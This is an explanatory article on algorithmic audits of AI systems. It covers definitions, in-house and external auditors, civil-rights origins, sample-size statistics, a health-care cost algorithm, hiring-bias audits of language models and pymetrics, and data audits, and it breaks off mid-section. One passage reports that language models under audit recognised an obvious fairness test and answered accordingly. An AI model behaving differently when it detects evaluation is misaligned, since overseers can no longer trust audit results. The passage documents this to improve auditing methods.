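# Algorithmic Audits of AI Systems: Their Types, Their Scope and What Makes Their Findings Count

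## What an AI audit is and how one proceeds

In an AI audit, someone independent of a system's developers assesses the system, or the data or organisation behind it, against stated expectations in order to hold the people responsible to account. Auditors have examined search engines, chatbots, welfare algorithms, image collections and software that employers use to screen job applicants. Auditors may work for the company that owns the system or for a consulting firm, or they may be academics, journalists, campaigners or regulators. Their methods range from statistical tests on thousands of outputs to workshops with families affected by an algorithm.

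Governments have begun to write audits into law. New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them of the largest online platforms. In *Auditer l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) describes auditing as the main tool of AI regulation everywhere, and warns that it could become the only one and become less effective with use.

The word "audit" is still used loosely. Lawmakers who write it into a bill may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out. This ambiguity allows audit washing, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to suggest that someone has properly checked its system.

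### Four conditions

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability.

Independence here means separation from the team that engineered the system. An auditor may work for the same company, provided that the auditor is sufficiently separate from that team or the audit is a separate process from engineering. This standard is less strict than the everyday meaning of "independent" suggests, so much of the auditing done inside companies qualifies.

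The target of an audit must be a specific object, ideally one connected to a system in real use. Stand-ins sometimes qualify. Because companies rarely disclose their training data, researchers often examine public datasets and infer industry practice from them. One audit of Proctorio, a company that makes software for monitoring students during online exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software that the product uses. Models that researchers train only as illustrations do not qualify.

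Expectations can come from law, a numerical threshold or a loose set of ethical principles. They may concern bias, safety, privacy or whether a product works at all.

An organisation is accountable when it must answer for what its AI system does and can face consequences. The auditor need not be able to impose those consequences. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as a source of information that courts, regulators, citizens' groups and others must still understand and apply.

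Under this definition, a laboratory that only runs its new model through a benchmark and publishes the score has not audited it. The test has a named target, but it isn't independent if the development team ran it, and a score alone doesn't set an expectation that the model could fail to meet. Diakopoulos would call this "evaluation" or "assurance". The laboratory could conduct an audit by having a separate unit test the model against a written requirement and report to someone able to stop the release.

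A paper that proposes a new mathematical measure of fairness also doesn't count as an audit, because it has no target. Birhane and colleagues left such abstract work out of their survey, and an earlier review, Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), excluded 16 papers on theory or methods.

A journalist's investigation can meet every criterion for an audit, whether or not the journalist uses the word. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. ProPublica had no tie to the company, named the product, measured it against an expectation that such errors should not affect one race more than another, and published its findings to hold someone accountable for the result.

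The last of the four conditions, an aim of accountability, is the least clear-cut. A study may leave that aim implicit, so whoever classifies it has to infer what its authors hoped it would lead to, and two careful readers could disagree.

*Auditing AI*, a short book published by MIT Press in 2026 and written by eleven researchers, lawyers and policy specialists as the Marquand House Collective, offers a different definition. As quoted by Diakopoulos, it defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. This definition requires rigour, whereas that of Birhane and colleagues does not. The quoted wording mentions neither independence nor purpose, although Diakopoulos cites the book for the view that the auditor's independence is a central issue. Read literally, it would count a product team's careful check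 of its own claims as an audit.

Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the book, defines audits much more narrowly in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), as a way to learn how a system works without direct access to its internals, typically from the outside and without the company's consent. That definition fits ProPublica's work well but would rule out most audits by a company's own staff. The definition of Birhane and colleagues is more useful for comparing audits across the field because it includes audits by both insiders and outsiders, leaving the auditor's position to be established for each audit.

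### In-house, commissioned and external auditors

Auditors differ most clearly in their relation to the organisation they examine. In an in-house audit, the organisation uses its own staff from outside the team that built the system. In a commissioned audit, an outside firm or body works under an agreement with the organisation, which usually pays for the work. In an external audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation.

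Writers label these arrangements in conflicting ways. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has any contractual relationship with the company it audits. That includes the company's own employees, hired consulting firms and even the "independent auditors" that large platforms must engage under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) instead uses the labels first-party, second-party and third-party.

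| Kind of audit | Term in Birhane and colleagues | Term in Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Internal | First-party | Amazon's review of an experimental hiring algorithm, which it abandoned |
| Commissioned | Internal | Second-party | The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a candidate-screening service |
| External | External | Third-party | ProPublica's analysis of Northpointe's risk scores |

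Companies and officials use the term "third-party" more loosely. When Facebook settled a US Justice Department case about bias in its advertising, the management consultancy Guidehouse became the "independent third-party reviewer". The hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a study of its product as a "third-party audit", although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Many members of the research community whose conference had accepted the paper objected in an open letter. The dispute mattered because a buyer or job applicant would take "third-party" to mean that the auditor had nothing to lose by reporting problems.

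In-house auditors can see a great deal and act early, but their employers seldom publish what they find. External auditors choose their own questions and can publish, but they struggle to get information and may face retaliation from the company. For this reason, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree. A credible and reasonably disinterested verifier can push an organisation to meet existing expectations, but exposing neglected risks requires an impartial investigator with no restrictions on the scope of the audit or the wording of the findings.

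### From a complaint to a demand

Birhane and colleagues divide auditing into four stages, though not every audit includes them all. To see how the stages fit together, suppose a city housing office ranks applications for emergency rent grants with scoring software from a private vendor, and a tenants' association hears from Spanish-speaking members whose applications have stalled.

The complaints lead to *harms discovery*, the stage in which auditors decide what to audit for. The association decides to audit the scoring software as the housing office uses it. It suspects that the software harms applicants who write in Spanish by giving them lower scores than other applicants with the same need. Other auditors identify a target and a suspected harm through their own investigations, without any complaint.

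In *standards identification*, the auditors name the expectation they will hold the target to. The association could use the office's published promise that households in equal need receive equal priority. It could also borrow the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

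In *performance analysis*, the auditors measure the software's output. The office gives the association a test account with black-box access, which means the auditors can only submit applications and read the scores. They write 500 applications, each in an English and a Spanish version with identical income, rent arrears and household size. The software places 300 of the English versions in the top tier (60%) and 210 of the Spanish ones (42%). The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 42/60, or 0.70. The software fails both standards. If 250 Spanish versions had reached the top tier, the software would have satisfied the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.83, but still failed to meet the office's own promise. The verdict would then have depended on which standard the auditors chose before they collected any data.

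*Audit communication and advocacy* comes last. The association sends the office its figures and demands that staff rescore every Spanish application on file, then briefs the city council and a local newspaper. An in-house auditor with the same figures would more likely take them to the legal, product or engineering team.

The association in this story became involved after the software was in use. Auditors can also work before deployment, as the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility did when it examined Google's celebrity-recognition service, or during development, while designers revise a system and test it in restricted settings. Early audits can prevent harm but rely on guesses about how people will use the product, while later ones can draw on what it actually did. Auditors may conduct these later audits once, at intervals or continuously. Diakopoulos observes that outsiders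 can take part before deployment only if the company invites them or the law requires it to admit them.

### Origins in civil-rights testing and in accounting

The method in the housing example is decades older than AI. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination. No civil-rights statute yet protected the victims, so the groups relied on persuasion, mainly by providing information about the extent of discrimination. Residents often gathered the data themselves. Some groups later met with the landlords or businesses they had audited to discuss the results.

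After Congress passed civil-rights laws, audit studies became a means of enforcing them. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large audits in which testers sought homes in person. Researchers matched the testers on age, appearance and other traits so that race was, as far as possible, the only difference between them. If agents treated Black testers worse over many visits, race was the likely explanation. The audits documented discrimination across the country and influenced federal policy.

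Matching people is difficult, however, and testers can differ in ways that researchers don't notice. Social scientists therefore turned to correspondence studies, which replace testers with written applications. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each, varied the signals of race, and found that résumés signaling a Black applicant received markedly fewer callbacks. Such studies control the comparison more tightly but cover less of the hiring process. An analysis of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment found that only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and that substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback.

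AI auditors adopted the central method of earlier audits, holding everything constant except one trait and comparing the outcomes. Many now use "sock puppets", computer programs that impersonate users of a platform, much as the fictitious résumés stood in for applicants. Others ask volunteers to hand over records of what a platform showed them, which captures real users' experience but gives up experimental control. Bandy credits Christian Sandvig and colleagues with the first overview of such methods, in 2014.

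Vecchione and colleagues also stress how algorithmic audits differ from social-science audits. A social-science audit is by definition an experiment about discrimination, but people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an "algorithmic audit", including purely observational studies and direct inspections of code. The researchers add that close partnership with affected communities had already faded in social science before computer scientists adopted the method.

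An early audit of software came out of a dispute between airlines. American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights. Competitors noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern, which Metaxa counts among the earliest known AI audits. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. In testimony that appears in HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the MIT Press book, American's president, Robert Crandall, called preferential display the competitive reason for building the system. The board eventually banned "display bias" in SABRE and similar systems. The competitors' evidence mattered because a regulator with authority over the airline took it up.

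The other source of AI auditing is financial auditing, which gave it its name and much of its professional framework. In-house AI auditors model their practice on regulated industries such as finance, aerospace and medical devices. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite US securities law from 1933 onwards as precedent for making audits compulsory. One advantage accountants have over most AI auditors is access. Metaxa notes that a company under financial audit has to hand over its records.

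The other advantage is a set of agreed criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an audit in general as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with existing standards. AI often lacks such standards, which may be why Birhane and colleagues ask only that the auditor articulate expectations. Respondents to a US government consultation, summarised in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, were divided on whether independent audits are possible before people agree on the criteria. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want AI auditing to adopt the features of financial auditing that it lacks, namely government-mandated audits and professional auditors who follow established standards under public oversight.

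### Three types of audit and the survey that separated them

Birhane and colleagues also sorted audits by what the auditor examines. A product audit examines the behaviour of a deployed product, a model or an algorithm. Their examples are YouTube's comment moderation, the models that help the US tax authority choose whose returns to check, and the language model GPT-3. They group the three together because researchers study them in similar ways. A data audit examines a dataset for training or testing AI systems, such as the image collection ImageNet.

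The third type is the ecosystem audit, which the researchers added while they were classifying papers. In an ecosystem audit, the auditor studies the people, institutions and working practices around a system. For example, one team held workshops with front-line workers and families about the algorithms that child-welfare services use.

To see how common each type was, the researchers searched the 2018 to 2022 proceedings of a group of smaller computing conferences by hand. They read titles and abstracts, and checked the full paper when they were unsure. They then searched two large digital libraries for papers with "audit", "accountability", "case study", "bias", "fairness" or "assurance" in the title. When a word returned more than 500 results in the larger library, they looked only at the 500 that the search engine ranked most relevant. The two searches produced 341 academic studies.

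The researchers' percentages for the 337 studies with abstracts correspond to 212 product audits, 46 data audits and 15 ecosystem audits. The remaining 64 are commentary on auditing itself, such as proposals for new methods and critiques of the practice. They fit the definition of an audit poorly, since most of them assess no particular system. Without them the sample holds 273 audits, of which 78% are product audits and about 5% ecosystem audits. The boundaries between types are also approximate, because the researchers counted each paper only under its best-fitting type. Only 56 of the 337 abstracts contain the word "accountability" or "accountable", so for many papers the people classifying them must have inferred the aim that made the study an audit.

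Bandy used a narrower definition, counting only empirical studies of public algorithmic systems that looked for problematic behaviour, and ended with 62 audits from an initial pool of more than 500 papers. That review excluded studies of input data and of how people experience an algorithm, so its definition would leave out many data and ecosystem audits.

Outside universities, Birhane and colleagues looked at six domains: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consulting agencies and corporate audit reports. They picked prominent organisations, such as ProPublica, the American Civil Liberties Union and the UK's data-protection regulator, and read their websites and published documents. This part of the survey describes how these organisations work and what has followed from their audits, but it cannot be used to estimate how many audits each domain produces. It also largely omits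 confidential work for paying clients.

The academic sample has gaps too. The researchers did not search general science journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, so they missed at least one audit that they cite themselves, a 2020 study of racial disparities in commercial speech recognition. They also left out economics and sociology journals, although audit studies began in the social sciences. The sample ends in 2022, just as chatbots based on large language models were reaching the general public.

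The evidence is also limited geographically, since nearly all of the organisations they examined outside academia are in North America or Europe. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) searched for commissioned and external audits of deployed systems in Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits from a decade in which governments there put hundreds of documented algorithms to use.

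## Auditing a product or model by its behaviour

In a behavioural audit, the auditor collects a system's outputs for known inputs and compares them with an expectation, as the tenants' association did in the housing-grant example. Real audits involve more choices than that example, and several of those choices can change the verdict.

### The steps of a behavioural audit

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rate job applicants differently by race or gender. Through a public-records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to rate applicants, so they built their own simple screening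 system around the models.

The auditor first chooses which decision to test. Here each model gave every applicant a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5, which an employer would turn into a decision by setting a cut-off. At a cut-off of 5, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. At 4 it selected white applicants more often, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise because there were only 801 applicants, but an auditor who tested only one cut-off could have reported any of the three results.

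Even a precisely measured gap would have been ambiguous, because the groups in this pool may have differed in experience and skill. The researchers therefore made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and masked details that might contradict them, such as a mention of a husband or wife. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, picked at random regardless of race or gender. The rest of the application stayed the same.

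Next they submitted the versions, with identical instructions, to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and compared the average scores of the groups. Most of the models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones.

The last step is to rule out other explanations. To check that the names worked as signals, the researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the rate of matches with the intended answers was usually above 90%. They also reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back, left out the interviews, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern held each time, but they tested these variations only on GPT-3.5.

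An audit can sometimes rely on a single counterexample instead of comparing averages. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, distinguish audits that check a precise rule from audits that explore how a system behaves in general. If a flight-search site says it lists flights by price, one flight listed above a cheaper one proves the claim false. Finding no violation proves much less, because most systems accept far more inputs than anyone can submit. If 1,000 randomly chosen queries produce no violation, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such queries would produce one.

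### Where the data come from

Matched inputs, like the eight versions of each teaching application, give the clearest evidence of cause because only the attribute under test differs systematically. But they test only the signal the auditor changed. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deletes every name before scoring. It would pass a test that swaps names but could still penalise a group through other clues. In their data, a simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after the researchers had removed names and pronouns.

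Realistic inputs can also be hard to make. An auditor can easily create a search query but not a convincing medical record or video. If the auditor uses real people's documents instead, privacy law applies. Le Merrer and colleagues, who write mainly about French and European law, warn that a judge might refuse evidence from an audit that submitted résumés found on the web.

Auditors often use sock puppets, which are simulated users run by a program, to study platforms that respond to a user's history. Each sock puppet follows a script, such as watching a set of videos, while the program records what the platform recommends next. The auditor controls the history completely, but the script is only a guess at how people behave, and the platform may detect and block the accounts. Bandy distinguishes "carrier puppets", whose actions affect the live system and may affect real people. For example,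 a simulated passenger who books a taxi takes a driver away from someone else.

Scraping means using a program to collect outputs in bulk from public pages or a developer interface. One audit submitted the same 62 keywords to several search engines and compared the diversity of the sources they returned. On a personalised service, however, the outputs a scraper collects may differ from what users see. Scraped data also seldom reveals the race, age or income of the people the outputs affect. Both scraping and sock puppets may breach a platform's terms of service, and an auditor without a legal right to test the system can face prosecution regardless of what the audit finds.

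Auditors can get realistic data from users who donate it. Volunteers may install a browser extension that records what they see, or export their account history and share it with the auditor. But volunteers are rarely typical of all users, and two volunteers who differ in race will differ in many other ways too. If one sees better job advertisements, the auditor cannot easily tell which difference was responsible.

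An organisation's own records cover everyone it assessed and sometimes include what happened afterwards, so they are the best source for checking whether a system's real decisions were right. However, an auditor can get them only if the organisation or one of its customers agrees to hand them over or is compelled to. The records may also lack the information the auditor most needs, such as applicants' race.

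### Measuring a gap and allowing for chance

Auditors who know the correct answer for each case can calculate a subgroup error rate, the share of one group's cases that the system gets wrong. Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis products, compared subgroup error rates. Hiring usually has no agreed correct answer, so auditors compare selection rates. The selection-rate difference is one group's selection rate minus another's, and the impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the selection-rate difference is 15 percentage points.

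Either kind of gap may arise partly by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 200 cases from each of two groups and finds error rates of 8% and 12%, a gap of 4 points. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed gap, so here it runs from about −2 to +10 points. The data are consistent with a serious disparity, no disparity, or even a small one in the opposite direction. With 2,000 cases per group and the same error rates, the interval narrows to about 2 to 6 points, and the auditor can reasonably conclude that the gap is real. Ten times as many cases make the interval only about a third as wide, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

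This problem is worst for small groups. If the auditor has 2,000 cases from the majority but still only 200 from the minority, the interval runs from about −1 to +9 points, hardly narrower than before, because extra majority cases cannot make up for too few minority ones. Splitting the minority further, for example into men and women, widens the intervals. An audit can therefore easily miss a disparity that affects a small group, and "no significant difference" may mean only that the auditor had too few cases. A useful report gives the interval as well as the gap.

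### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Optum, a health-services company, sold the product, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Health systems used it to screen 70 million people a year, according to the maker's estimate, which Obermeyer repeats in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

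The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments for patients with complex needs. At the hospital in the study, the algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, asked doctors to consider those above the 55th, and excluded the rest.

The hospital's records gave the researchers unusually rich data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The data included the algorithm's inputs and scores, the outcome it predicted, medical records and insurance claims. The researchers were external auditors of the product, working with data from one of its users, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

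The audit compared patients who had the same score. If the score reflected need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with equal scores would be equally sick on average, but Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs, which don't depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

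The developers trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, without using race as an input. They reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, who at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, practical barriers to reaching care, and discrimination or mistrust between patients and doctors. Because the algorithm predicted costs rather than illness, its accurate forecasts understated Black patients' needs, and an audit that only compared those forecasts with actual costs would have missed the problem.

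To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a working product would have to predict. The researchers therefore also used the hospital's data to train three algorithms of their own, which differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost thus nearly doubled the Black share, though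 it remained well below the simulated figure. The loss of accuracy was modest. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions algorithm accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the total-cost algorithm.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

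When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They agreed to continue the work without payment, aiming to include the improvements in a later version. The 84% reduction comes from a test on the manufacturer's data, and Obermeyer and colleagues do not report that hospitals had received a corrected product.

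Access to the target made this response possible. Outsiders who saw only the scores might have documented the disparity, but they could not have told the company which part of the design to change.

### Language models in the recruiter's chair

For language models, researchers have turned mostly to matched inputs, because anyone can send a model thousands of invented applications cheaply. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

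The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named one in 443. In all the other pairs, both candidates received the same answer. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points within firms.

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women.

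Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave acceptably. That may be right, but their evidence for the older generation comes from one model. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 on the teaching applications, and it gave higher scores to women and minority applicants. A different version or task could explain the conflict, so a model's release date does not reliably predict the direction of its bias.

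An audit's findings can also depend on which output the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Average estimated salaries were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. A model could therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when estimating pay.

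These versions differed in how they described the applicant as well as in the name. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and the male one a "technical" professional, because Keita and colleagues wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women. They therefore reran 300 résumés on four of the models, using the same description in the male and female versions. For the ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of the four models, but for the senior expert they did so in only one. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

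The most thorough attempt to rule out other explanations, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no demographic gap distinguishable from chance. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. In hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

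A null result is weak evidence if the test could not have detected an effect, so the researchers planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings to check whether their method would detect them. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as one that an earlier study had reported in charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

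Their checks also exposed problems that could mislead other auditors:

- The order of the list mattered. Candidates whom the researchers listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one.
- The models could identify an obvious test. Given four identical applications under different names, they ranked all four as equal every time, and when the researchers asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. The researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality to learn anything from the rankings.
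- In one subset Black names had landed on weaker applications by accident. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points that shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared like with like.

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that auditors should use several question formats, plant a known disparity, and check the make-up of every subsample. Their null result covers only names, tested on twelve base profiles in each field. It does not rule out other biases in a model, such as bias against a dialect, or bias in a product built on that model.

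### The 2026 Stanford study of deployed hiring tools

Employers use hiring tools as part of a longer process in which people also make decisions, so a test of the tool alone may not predict who gets the job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore follows candidates through several stages of recruitment. Records from real use are scarce, but a team led from Stanford University obtained a large set from pymetrics, the vendor whose "third-party audit" had prompted the open letter.

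The agreement this time gave pymetrics 30 days to review a draft, and the company could remove only its confidential information. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of other people in pymetrics's database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were marked "do not recommend", which the researchers treat as a rejection because employers were unlikely to look at those applicants again.

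The researchers looked for adverse impact, which under US guidelines means that a group's selection rate fails the four-fifths rule and that the difference is statistically significant. When they pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact on any racial group. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, so the researchers repeated the test for each position.

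| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games contained no overt information about race.

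Pooling can hide such disparities in two ways. One is that disparities in opposite directions can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, illustrates this with warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The warehouse tool selects 70 Black and 50 white applicants, while the finance tool selects 30 Black and 50 white applicants. When the results are pooled, each group has a selection rate of 50%, even though the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.60.

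The other is dilution. Suppose there are ten jobs, again with 100 applicants from each group. Nine select 60% of both groups, and the tenth selects 60 white applicants but only 30 Black ones. The pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95, which hides the disparity in the tenth job. Dilution probably hid more at pymetrics, since very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

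When an audit tests hundreds of positions separately, some will appear to fail by chance. Before the researchers corrected for this, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 10.6% did afterwards. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded many small ones. Even 30 applicants from one group can be too few to establish a difference. If a position selects 180 of 300 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.72, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

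About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that there was more adverse impact than they could count. However, applicants who reported their race may differ from those who didn't, so the percentages may not hold for all applicants. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, in which the employer may defend the tool as necessary for the job, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

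### When one vendor serves many employers

The records also tracked individuals across employers, which an audit of a single company cannot do, so the researchers could measure how often people were rejected everywhere they applied. If four unconnected employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants at random, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by every one by chance. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate to calculate how many people would be rejected everywhere if the decisions were independent. The observed number was higher, however many positions people applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

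The 4% figure, which has attracted attention, represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

The way the vendor worked explains much of the pattern. It stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any other position within 330 days, so a person who played badly once was assessed on the same results by every employer they applied to through the service in that period. Models varied in how they weighed the results, but those that weighed them similarly tended to reject the same people. In 42 cases employers shared the same model, so anyone who applied to two of them received the same assessment from both, though few people in the data did so.

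For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the field experiment with human employers, which had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection was no more common in that experiment than it would be if the companies had decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may come from centralised assessment. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the experiment's résumés were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers who judged independently but valued the same abilities would also reject some people more often than chance would predict. The researchers had no separate measure of ability and acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection.

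The researchers could test whether the rejected applicants had applied for the wrong jobs. Because the models always give the same answer for the same input, pymetrics was able to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of them. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, a simulation limited people to positions similar to those they had actually sought. They then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

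## Auditing training and test datasets

Different developers often train unrelated AI systems on the same dataset. A fault in the data can then affect all of those systems, but an audit of one product would reveal it only in that product. According to VentureBeat, other publications had cited the image dataset 80 Million Tiny Images more than 1,700 times by the time its first known audit appeared.

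A flawed test set can hide the same fault in every system that developers check against it. Suppose 95 of the 100 photographs in a face-analysis test show light-skinned people. A product that fails on every dark-skinned face can still score 95%, and so can any competitor with the same weakness. Gender Shades built its own test set for this reason.

### How a data audit proceeds

The auditor first decides which items to examine. A random sample works well for common faults. If reviewers find 30 wrong labels among 1,000 randomly chosen images, about 3% of the whole dataset is probably mislabelled. A random sample can easily miss rare content, so finding it requires a different approach. An audit of the image dataset LAION-5B confirmed 1,008 illegal items among 5.85 billion entries. At that rate, one in 5.8 million, a random sample of a million entries would probably have contained none.

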